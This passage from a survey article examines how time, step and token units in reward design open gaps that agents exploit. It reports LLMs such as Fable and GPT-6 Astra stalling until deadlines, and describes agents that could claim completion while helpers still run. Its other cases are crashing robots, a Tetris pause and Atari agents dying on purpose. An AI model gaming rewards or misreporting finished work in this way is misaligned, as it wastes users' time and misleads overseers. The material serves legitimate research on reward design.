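where r is the reward for accuracy, t is the time taken and T_max is the limit. The last term is 0.71λ if the model uses half its time and λ if it uses all of it. It is meant to encourage longer reasoning, but waiting earns it too. On one question in the AgentTime experiments, Fable had its answer after about 20 seconds of a requested 75, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. Under this reward, a model would gain by stalling in that way until just before the deadline.

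The model that Ma and colleagues trained does not always use all the time it is allowed. In a published example, it answered after 1.36 of the 5.31 seconds allowed. One example doesn't show how often it stalled on other questions.

The table shows how often the model finished when limited to three-quarters of its normal time. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
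|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Imitating timed examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Imitation, then the timed reward | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. The reward added at most seven points, which is two questions if AIME has its usual 30. Accuracy under the time limit also rose between the first and last rows, from 20% to 36% on GPQA and from 42% to 52% on MATH. During training, Ma and colleagues multiplied the reported generation time by a factor that simulated faster or slower machines. This should make it harder for a model to rely on a fixed guess about tokens per second.

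### Tokens, money and seconds

A token count measures how much text the models process, but it omits tool delays and treats a token from a small model like one from a large model. An agent can lower the count by switching to a larger model that needs fewer tokens, even if each token takes more compute. *COLLATOR* (2026) addresses this by weighting each helper's tokens by the capacity of its model. An agent can also lower the count by passing its reasoning to an outside tool whose tokens aren't counted, or to any helper if only the coordinator's tokens are counted.

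Training with a strict token budget can also make a model worse at using extra tokens later. Kimi Team saw this in earlier models, which kept cutting their reasoning short even when they had tokens left. To fix this, the team alternated between training with and without a budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model already solved often enough. This shortened output by 25 to 30% with little effect on performance.

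Money puts tokens, model sizes and tool fees on one scale, but the total depends on prices. An agent can reduce its bill without doing less computing by using a discounted provider or running work on the user's own computer. The price of a given run can also be ambiguous. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko valued their subscription usage at $48,000 by list prices, which may differ from what the subscriptions cost. A bill also doesn't measure waiting time, so an agent that sleeps for an hour may cost no more than one that answers at once.

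Elapsed time measures the user's wait directly but doesn't include how many machines are working. An agent could start ten helpers on the same subtask and keep the first good result. The user would get the answer sooner but pay for ten attempts. The agent could also lower the measured time without saving any by reporting that it has finished while its helpers are still working, much as GPU programs hid work from the timer.

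Times also vary with server load, so the same behaviour can earn different rewards at different hours. Shi and colleagues reduced this problem in their tests by using one provider, turning off the reuse of stored responses and averaging three runs. Their reward penalizes both elapsed time and dollar cost, so redundant helpers lower the reward, but the designer still has to decide how many dollars a second is worth.

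## Steps and episodes: when the policy decides how long an attempt lasts

Many rewards include a fixed amount for every step. A designer may subtract a point per step to encourage speed, or add one for each step that a robot stays on its feet. The total then depends on the episode's length, which the policy can often change. It can end an episode early by crashing or giving up, or prolong it by doing nothing.

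Let b be the fixed amount per step and R everything else the agent earns. An episode of T steps has the return

R + b·T.

If all episodes are equally long, b·T is the same for every policy, so b doesn't affect how policies rank. If the policy controls T, b rewards or penalizes longer episodes depending on its sign, so changing it can reverse the ranking of two policies.

### Crashing to save steps

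A robot has to drive to a goal 30 steps away. It earns 20 points on arrival and loses 1 point per step. A crash ends the episode and costs a further 5 points. Driving to the goal earns

20 − 30 = −10,

and crashing after 3 steps earns

−3 − 5 = −8.

The robot scores higher by crashing. The designer added the step penalty to discourage detours, but it applies to every step, not just those spent on detours, so the robot can reduce its total penalty by crashing early.

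From n steps away, driving earns 20 − n, which is more than the −8 for crashing as long as n is below 28. A robot tested only from nearby starting points would drive to the goal every time, and the designer might never see the problem. The policy may also learn to crash in places where driving could earn more. Suppose a 20-step route exists, which would earn 0. A policy that has so far found only routes of 30 steps or more still earns more by crashing, and it may settle on that before it finds the shorter route.

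Adjusting the numbers moves the limit but doesn't remove it. For example, halving the step penalty raises the limit from 28 steps to 53. A more robust fix is to penalize a crashed robot for the steps left in the episode. If an episode can last 100 steps, a robot that crashes at any point then loses 105 points in total, which is worse than even the slowest drive to the goal.

A language agent that can submit its answer at any time faces a similar choice. Suppose it gets 1 point for solving a task and loses 0.02 points per turn. On a task that takes 40 turns and succeeds 60% of the time, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while giving up after one turn scores −0.02. On a 10-turn task with the same odds, its expected score is 0.4. Training would therefore teach it to abandon long tasks while still doing well on short ones. The incentive to quit is strongest at the start. After 30 turns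 of the long task, it would lose another 0.2 points by finishing but have a 60% chance of gaining 1, so continuing has the higher expected score.

Arora and Zanette's length penalty avoids this fault because it applies only to correct answers, so giving up early gains nothing.

### Standing still to collect a bonus

Designers of simulated walking robots often add a bonus for each step that the robot stays upright, which reverses the problem. If a robot gets 1 point for each upright step and another 0.5 for each step of forward movement, standing still for a 1,000-step episode earns 1,000 points, while walking clumsily and falling after 200 steps earns 300. Walking for the whole episode would earn 1,500, so the reward ranks the best policy correctly. But a robot still learning to walk has to stay up for at least 667 steps to earn more than it would by standing still, and training may never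 get it that far.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained an agent without discounting on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for moving forward and a bonus for staying up. The agent learned to stay in place, which still earned the bonus. The bonus was only part of the cause. The agent's input also didn't include the time left in the episode, which made training unstable. A version that received this information learned to hop.

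Ma and colleagues' reward for timed answers has a similar weakness, because a model gets a higher reward by stalling until just before the deadline. GPT-6 Astra stalled in much the same way in some of the AgentTime runs, where it slept through part of its requested working time.

### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

A step bonus can exist without anyone choosing it. In imitation learning, the agent learns from recordings of an expert, and a common method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), also learns the reward. It trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. For a state s and action a, D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert. The policy receives more reward for steps with a higher D(s, a).

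*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the usual formulas for turning D into a reward have a hidden bias toward longer or shorter episodes. The table gives the reward for one step, using natural logarithms.

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Keep going |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | End early |
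| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Depends on D |

All three rise with D, so each gives the higher reward to whichever of two steps looks more like the expert's. But their zero points differ, which matters because an agent normally earns zero once its episode has ended. Any step is therefore better than stopping under the first formula and worse than stopping under the second.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first bias with two places, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. The policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator would judge the steps as follows:

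- A to B makes up half of the moves in both recordings, so D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.693.
- B to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the policy's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.099.
- B to A never occurs in the expert's recording, so D = 0 and the reward is 0.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns

0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78,

and the detour earns

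0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44.

The policy scores higher than the expert it is supposed to copy. Training the discriminator further wouldn't help. However many times the policy circles before it reaches the goal, exactly half of its moves go from A to B, the same share as in the expert's recording, so the reward for that move stays at 0.693. Circling forever would be worth about 35. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that researchers working on hand-written rewards had described such loops as early as 1999.

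The second formula can reward an agent for failing early. If a walking robot imitates the expert so well that D = 0.5 at every step, it earns −0.69 per step, or −693 over 1,000 steps. A robot that falls over after ten steps that look nothing like the expert's, with D = 0.01, earns −46 in total. Discounting at 0.99 narrows the gap to −69 against −44, but falling over still scores higher.

The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but it tends to favour early endings at the start of training. An untrained agent's steps are easy to tell from an expert's, so nearly all of them get negative rewards, and the agent often learns to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

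### What the experiments found

Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the survival bias by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the first formula gave a constant reward of 0.69 per step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000 on Hopper's own reward, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. Standing upright for 1,000 steps would score about the same at Hopper's usual bonus of 1 point per step, so the agent may have learned little more than how not to fall. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the expert.

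The bias hurts performance on tasks that reward speed. In two such tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, or push one block up against another. With the first formula and no reward after the end of an episode, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The example of A and B predicts this failure, though it could have other causes.

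The proposed repair gives the end of an episode a reward of its own. Theorists often treat a finished episode as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, called an absorbing state, in which it earns 0 forever. Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator set this reward instead. They add the absorbing state to the recordings of both expert and policy, with an extra input to mark it. If the last real step earns r and each step in the absorbing state earns r_end, the return from the last step is

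r + γ·r_end + γ²·r_end + … = r + r_end × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, r_end counts 99 times.

An expert that finishes quickly spends much of its recording in the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns to associate that state with the expert, and reaching it brings a high reward. If the expert keeps walking while the policy falls, the state appears mostly in the policy's recordings, and under the third formula falling brings a large penalty, which is a learned version of penalizing a crashed robot for the steps it avoided.

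With this repair and the third formula, the new algorithm quickly learned both arm tasks from the same sort of imperfect human demonstrations. The failed runs used the first formula, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the formula from that of the absorbing state. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore also ran the third formula with and without the learned final reward. They report that this formula also needs the repair, because agents otherwise stop early to escape penalties. Adding the infinite sum directly by the formula above was much less stable in practice than letting the algorithm learn its value step by step.

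### Time limits and real endings

Engineers also set time limits on episodes. A robot that has learned to hop could go on forever, so the training program resets it after perhaps 1,000 steps to give it more varied experience. An episode can then end because the robot fell or because time ran out. Pardo and colleagues showed that an algorithm that treats both as the same event learns the wrong values.

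Many algorithms estimate the value v(s) of each state s, meaning the discounted reward that the policy will collect from there on. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate for the old state towards a target:

- r + γ·v(s′) if the episode continues
- r if it has ended

Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. Take a robot that earns 1 point per step and never falls. At γ = 0.99, its future is always worth 100, and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the algorithm counts the time limit as an ending, the target for the last step is 1. The robot may be in the same pose as it was fifty steps earlier, so the algorithm gets targets of 100 and 1 for the same pose and learns a value in between. This error distorts training, although no policy exploits it.

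The right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should keep adding γ·v(s′) when time runs out and drop it only when the task itself ends. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. They trained Hopper this way in 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. In another test, an agent pushed a cube to one target after another. Its 50-step training episodes left time for about one target, but over 1,000 steps it reached far more targets than an agent trained in the standard way.

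If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show why with a game in which the agent can wait for 0 points or jump for 1 point. After jumping, it is trapped and loses 1 point per step until time runs out. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't do this reliably, so its best option is never to jump. Telling the agent how much time remained improved its performance and made training more stable across 19 simulated control tasks.

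In 300-step episodes, a Hopper that knew the time left also learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain a little distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. The dive is a good strategy if the goal is to travel far in 300 steps. But if the designers had wanted a robot that keeps hopping, the dive would exploit a gap between the reward and their goal, because it gains distance by relying on an ending that exists only in training.

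### Lives, levels and a pause button

A video game's rules determine when a life, a level or a whole game ends, and the engineer chooses which of these counts as an episode. Several well-known cases from the 2010s depend on that choice.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which makes random variations of a network, plays one episode with each and combines the best. They let an episode run through all of the agent's lives, up to 25,000 steps, so that the agent could learn strategies that span several lives. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, one agent found such a strategy that they had not had in mind. It collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died, and the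 points for killing it were enough to earn back the lost life. The agent kept repeating this.

The game counted points and lives correctly, and the policy raised its score by keeping the episode going. If the episode had ended with the first death, the extra life would have been worthless to the agent. But that rule would also have prevented the agent from learning any legitimate plan that involves losing a life.

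A second Q*bert agent scored close to a million points in a different way. After finishing the first level, it jumped about, apparently at random, while the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly. The game never moved on to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug in the game and don't know what triggers it. The trick failed in 22 of 30 test games. It belongs with the counting errors, since the game awarded points its designers presumably never intended, and redefining an episode would not have fixed it.

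Another Atari agent lost lives on purpose to stay on an easy level. In Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out a coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that earlier researchers had found. By dying at a precise moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1. It earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Training favours whatever earns more now, whereas a human player would accept lower scores for a while to learn the second level. When Saunders and colleagues blocked the usual way of dying, the agent eventually learned to die by waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen.

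The Tetris case is older and did not involve reinforcement learning. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy published playfun, a program that plays Nintendo games without being given their aims. It uses a recording of Murphy playing to find places in the console's memory where the numbers tend to rise, then tries many sequences of button presses and keeps the ones that raise those numbers the most.

In Tetris, each placed piece earns a few points, so playfun dropped pieces as fast as it could and completed no lines. When the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Its search looked only a limited distance ahead, and near the end every sequence without a pause led to a lost game. Pausing, like standing still for a walking robot, prolongs the attempt but makes no progress on the task.

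The program also paused in Bubble Bobble, a platform game, but there it made better use of the time. It waited about a thousand frames while the search tried random continuations, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that pausing looked like slight progress because some of the rising numbers, such as the position in the background music, kept rising while the game was paused.

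### One reward per game

Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves have the opposite arrangement. They get one reward at the end of the game, for a win, draw or loss, with no penalty for each move. A win after 40 moves earns the same reward as one after 190, so the reward does not favor finishing sooner once the program is winning.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source program of this type, based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network originally estimated only the expected score of a position. Since 2019, it has estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss instead (Lc0, 2023). Neither output shows how soon the win will come. If five moves all win with near certainty, their estimates are almost equal, and the program's choice depends on small errors. It may then move its pieces back and forth for a long time, which players call shuffling.

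In May 2020, Oliver Brausch, who wrote another chess program, posted an example to the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique* (corres, Blass and others, 2018). Lc0 was playing Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and by Brausch's account had a won game from move 40, but it didn't give checkmate until move 192. Along the way, it promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, then let Stockfish take its last knight for nothing. A king and rook can force mate against a lone king in at most 16 moves, but Lc0 took 49.

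The 50-move rule probably explains the number 49. It lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. In the 39 moves after Stockfish took the knight, Lc0's evaluation of its position fell from about 70 to about 7, presumably because a draw was becoming more likely. Slow moves were now worse than fast ones, and Lc0 finished the game with one move to spare. Brausch had seen the same pattern in other won endgames.

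The program earns the same reward for a quick win as for a slow one, so it can't exploit the gap by shuffling. Slow wins can still be a problem, because a longer game leaves more chances for a mistake and wastes the time of anyone who has to run it.

A penalty per move would bring back the problem of the crashing robot. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a draw earns 0, and each move loses 0.01. A win in 192 moves would then score 1 − 1.92 = −0.92, and a draw in 30 moves would score −0.30, so the program would do better to draw. Discounting never ranks a win below a draw, but it encourages gambling on a quick win. At a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a certain win in 150 moves is worth 0.22, while an even chance of winning in 50 moves, with a draw otherwise, is worth 0.30.

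A safer approach uses game length only to break ties. A post in the forum thread *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD* suggested a bonus for winning lines that would shrink as the line got longer and be too small to affect the choice between a winning move and a drawing one. Lc0's developers adopted a similar idea in version 0.25, which added a network output, the moves-left head, that predicts how many moves remain in the game (Lc0, 2020). They hoped it would steer the search towards shorter wins. They also hoped to use it in the games Lc0 plays against itself for training, so that later networks would learn not to shuffle even without the extra output.

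The default settings in Lc0's *Engine parameters* keep the effect small. Lc0 scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and it considers game length only when the score is above 0.80 or below −0.80. It adds a bonus of at most 0.03 to moves that shorten the game when it is winning, and favours moves that lengthen the game when it is losing. With this cap, Lc0 may accept a very slightly less certain win to finish sooner, but it won't give up a win for a quick draw. Early users found that this greatly reduced the shuffling but did not stop it completely.

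## Actions per minute and single moments: speed limits in video games

Chess players take turns, so a chess program can't move more often than its opponent. In a real-time game, both sides can act at any moment, and a player who acts faster gets more done. Computers can act far faster than people, so designers often limit how many actions an agent may take in a given time.

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight, all at the same time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the most successful earlier programs used superhuman abilities, such as taking tens of thousands of actions per minute. The game's makers designed it around human speed, and removing that limit changes the nature of the game. Winning by steering every soldier separately doesn't show that a program can plan.

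A speed limit constrains the policy and is not part of the reward. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that Vinyals and colleagues describe, earned 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus some rewards for following human strategies. None of these rewards depended on how fast it acted. If it exceeded the speed limit, the software dropped the extra actions. Training therefore searches for the policy that wins most often among those that take at most N actions in any W seconds.

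An agent can still exploit a limit on actions per minute, because the limit applies to the total over a window of time, while a battle may be decided in a single second.

### Fifty actions in five seconds

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. Project lead Oriol Vinyals then gave the limits on the agent's speed, which his team had based on statistics from human players. The last column is calculated from the other two.

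| Window | Limit (actions per minute) | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The first limit allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions in five seconds. An agent could take all 50 within one second, a momentary rate of 3,000 per minute, and then do nothing for four seconds. The longer windows don't prevent this, because an agent could take 50 actions at once every ten seconds and stay within all four limits.

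The game slows this burst somewhat. It advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, so if the agent takes at most one action per step, 50 actions take at least 2.25 seconds. That is still about 1,330 actions per minute during the burst.

AlphaStar's policy also controlled the number of seconds per action, because each action included a decision about how long to wait before looking at the game again. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports an average delay of 350 milliseconds between seeing something and acting on it, but this average could combine long waits in quiet periods with short ones in battle.

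### Who was faster in battle

AlphaStar was the slowest of the three players on average. DeepMind gives 277 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Many observers still complained that AlphaStar had won through bursts of speed and precision that no human could match.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked this complaint against recordings of the games, using five-second averages. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute and MaNa at 615. But MaNa's peaks came early, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar peaked during the battle that probably won it the game, and most of its actions then were precise commands to its units.

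Korzekwa then compared action rates in combat alone. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in battle, and he found no clear case above 450 after excluding redundant clicks and orders to buildings. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in 14 battles against MaNa and 500 in six of them. Its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won.

Korzekwa judged by eye what counted as combat, and he is not an expert player. He also used five-second averages, which can't show a one-second burst and so may understate AlphaStar's fastest moments. The figures show that AlphaStar was faster in battle, but nobody replayed the matches with a lower limit, so it is unclear whether it would have lost at human speed.

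Human averages are high partly because many of the actions do nothing. TLO used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command while held down. With the right settings, a keyboard can send over 100 repeats per second, or 6,000 per minute. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his play against the game's built-in opponent, his rate rose from 50 to 130 actions per minute, and he did about as well as before.

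This also undermines the limits. A professional who reaches 600 actions per minute may be repeating one key, while an agent held to the same rate can give 50 different, accurate orders in five seconds. AlphaStar also wasted some actions, a habit it learned from imitating human games, but Korzekwa saw no such waste when its action rate peaked in combat.

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than a higher click rate, faster reactions or its view of the whole map. It cited the agent's low average click rate and 350-millisecond reaction delay, and trained a second version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. This version was almost as strong in tests against other agents, although MaNa beat an early copy of it. The camera test provides little evidence about bursts, because it changed what the agent could see, not how fast it could act. Five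 days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that TLO's rate was inflated and that AlphaStar's rate of effective actions during bursts was sometimes higher than both players'.

AlphaStar's games are open to different interpretations. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a match report on a StarCraft site, lists building too many workers among the choices that professionals would question, but DeepMind describes the same habit as a strategy the agents discovered. Irpan (2019), a reinforcement-learning researcher, suggests that AlphaStar's heavy use of one unit, the Stalker, may only work with superhuman control. If so, the loose limit on actions per minute influenced which strategies the agent learned as well as how well it carried them out.

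A former semi-professional player, commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, rejects the whole complaint, arguing that skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very quickly, so a faster player is simply better. On that view, there is no exploitable gap unless the designers wanted to test planning at human speed, as DeepMind did.

### The tighter limit

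For the version in the Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues allowed 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. This is 264 per minute, less than half of the earlier five-second limit. DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), explains how the units differ. One agent action can select units, give an order and choose a target, which the game may count as three actions. The game could therefore show up to 792 actions per minute for an agent at its limit. Camera movements count toward the agent's limit, but the game doesn't count them.

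The new limit still applies to a window. At one action per 45-millisecond step, an agent could spend all 22 actions in one second and then wait four seconds. The change shortened the longest possible burst at full speed from 2.25 seconds to one second.

In practice, the agent's peaks were well below those of its human opponents. The table shows the game's count of actions per minute for each side, broken down by the race it played.

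| Race | AlphaStar: average | AlphaStar: maximum | Humans: average | Humans: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 755 | 260 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 621 | 234 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 1,192 | 317 | 4,199 |

The human maximum of 4,199 actions per minute is 70 per second, which must come mostly from held keys. In several games that players believed they had played against this version, Korzekwa found peaks of at most 380 actions per minute over five seconds, and none of the peaks occurred in battle.

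AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. Its best rating was 6,275, with Protoss. TLO, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, was rated 6,336. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. The earlier version had beaten him 5–0, but the difference between the two versions' results doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the new agent also had to use a camera, play three races instead of one and handle several maps.

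Vinyals and colleagues varied only the limit in a smaller experiment with agents playing agents. A lower limit made the agents much weaker and, surprisingly, so did a higher one. The researchers suspect that agents allowed more actions focus on fine control instead of learning varied strategies. If they are right, a speed limit can help training as well as make a match fairer.

### Four frames per decision

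Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning since the early 2010s, usually have a different kind of speed limit. The game produces 60 frames per second, but the agent normally chooses an action once every four frames, and the software repeats that action in between. This gives 15 decisions per second, or 900 per minute. The rate is high, but the decisions are evenly spaced, so an agent can't save them up for a burst.

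The game awards points as it runs, regardless of how many decisions the agent makes. Changing how long each action is repeated therefore doesn't change the points that a given stretch of play earns, but it does change what the agent can do and how easily it learns. In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) used an evolutionary method to train networks on six games, skipping 0, 20, 60 or 180 frames between decisions. The table compares their best result for each game with the results of two earlier methods, HNEAT, which skipped no frames, and DQN, which skipped two or three.

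| Game | Best skip | Score | HNEAT | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0 | 34 | 44 | 168 |
| Pong | 0 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 1,952 |
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 4,092 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 581 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,705 |

In Seaquest, the best agent made one decision every three seconds. At that rate, agents always scored 0 in Breakout, where the player has to move a paddle under a ball. No single interval between decisions suits all six games, so using the same one for all of them favours some games over others.

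The ranking of the methods also depends partly on the frame skip, which differed for each method, and on training time. HNEAT ran for 150 generations, while Braylan and colleagues ran their method for 200. After 150 generations, their Q*bert score was 2,020, slightly below HNEAT's.

Long repeats can help because they reduce the number of decisions in a task. Five minutes of play contain 18,000 frames, which is 4,500 decisions at the usual repeat of four but about 100 at a repeat of 180. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) conclude in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* that this gain can make up for the loss of control. Braylan and colleagues point out that long repeats also rule out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes.

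*Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) lets the agent choose how many frames to repeat each action, much as AlphaStar chose when to look again. The agent can't exploit this choice directly, because the game awards points for what happens on the screen. If the agent also received a reward or penalty for each decision, it could increase its total reward just by changing how often it decides.

Miscounting frames is a more common problem. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes game frames, which the game produces, from training frames, which the agent sees and acts on. There are usually four game frames for every training frame, and it can be hard to tell which kind a paper means. If a programmer reads a cap of 18,000 game frames as 18,000 decisions, each episode can last up to 20 minutes instead of five.

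### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

Researchers also cap the length of Atari episodes, but the cap varies. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) found that most of the recent work allowed 30 minutes, while an influential set of guidelines allowed five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed, and the longer cap makes the score about six times as high with no change in skill.

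A cap can hide real differences too. Three leading agents had almost the same scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out, so small random variations decided their order. Toromanoff and colleagues think another published Atlantis score, 2,311,815, was too high for any agent to have reached in 30 minutes.

They tested two agents, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, under three caps. The table shows the average score over 58 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%.

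| Time allowed | Rainbow | Rainbow-IQN | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14.9% | 17.6% | 0 and 0 |
| 30 minutes | 17.1% | 20.2% | 1 and 1 |
| No fixed limit | 24.5% | 30.9% | 3 and 4 |

Rainbow-IQN led Rainbow under every time cap, but its lead more than doubled without one. In Asteroids, for example, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs, while Rainbow never did. The cap also affects comparisons with people, because the record holders had played for hours and an agent limited to five minutes had little chance of matching them. Most of the averages come from a single training run per game, so small differences are unreliable.

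Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the cap and ending an episode only after five minutes without any reward. This rule ends games that a software bug has frozen, but it doesn't stop an agent that keeps collecting a small reward. In Bank Heist, the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. This is a milder version of what the Q*bert agent did when it traded lives for points to prolong its game.

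Bowling is a clearer example of an agent exploiting a unit mismatch. The training software clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep rewards on a common scale, so the agent's reward depended on how often it scored rather than on how many points it got. The agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, which earned more reward but a lower score.

### Limits for newer agents

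In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best human League of Legends team to play Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, under a speed limit. *TLoL* (2025) quotes the terms, which let the model watch the monitor only through a camera, with "reaction latency and click rate no faster than human". The terms don't give a number or a time window. If the click rate is averaged over a minute, they would allow the same bursts as AlphaStar's first limits. There is no public report that the match has taken place.

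Language models are often too slow to need a speed limit. D20 Bench's *Independent Analysis of AI Game Masters* tests them as referees of a turn-based role-playing game and reports their response times separately from their scores. The median time to answer a player's action ranges from 3.5 to 26.1 seconds. Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring model, was also the slowest. In a turn-based game the players wait for it, but in StarCraft a model at that speed would take about two actions per minute.

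## Seconds and control steps in robots

A robot moves continuously, but the policy that controls it chooses actions at intervals. The number of choices per second is the control frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). At 10 Hz, the policy picks an action every 100 milliseconds, and at 100 Hz, every 10 milliseconds. Between choices, the motors keep following the last command, much as Atari software repeats each action for several frames.

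A cup that slips from a robot's gripper takes the same time to hit the floor at any control frequency. But a standard learning algorithm receives only a sequence of observations, actions and rewards, without the duration of each step. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) therefore distinguishes algorithmic time, which is counted in steps, from physical time, which is k·δt seconds for k steps of δt seconds each.

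At a fixed control frequency, the policy can't change how many seconds a step lasts, so it can't exploit the mismatch between seconds and steps. But an engineer can change the frequency, which changes what several of the learning algorithm's settings mean.

### How far ahead a discount factor looks

The discount factor γ is one of these settings. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. At 10 Hz, 100 steps cover 10 seconds, but at 100 Hz they cover only 1 second. A reward three seconds away keeps 74% of its value at 10 Hz and 5% at 100 Hz. Raising the frequency to make a robot more responsive may therefore keep it from planning as far ahead.

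To keep the horizon fixed in seconds, Tallec and colleagues define the discount γ and the reward r per second and convert both to the step length:

γ_step = γ^δt and r_step = r·δt.

A discount of 0.99 per step at 10 Hz is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per second. Keeping the same discount per second at 100 Hz requires a discount per step of 0.904^0.01, or about 0.999. The agent then looks ahead about 1,000 steps, which is 10 seconds, the same as at 10 Hz.

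The reward needs converting only if it builds up over time. Suppose the robot that could crash to save steps is 1.5 seconds from its goal and 0.3 seconds from a crash. As before, it earns 20 points for the goal and loses 1 point per step and 5 for crashing.

| | 10 Hz | 100 Hz, same penalty per step | 100 Hz, penalty × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the goal | 20 − 15 = 5 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
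| Crash | −3 − 5 = −8 | −30 − 5 = −35 | −3 − 5 = −8 |

The unconverted penalty makes crashing the better choice at the higher frequency. The goal bonus and crash penalty are the same in every column because the robot receives them only once, however many steps it takes.

Some rewards don't depend on the control frequency. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot built for learning experiments. Its reward at each step is the distance it moved in the desired direction during that step, so a metre of progress gives the same total reward at any frequency.

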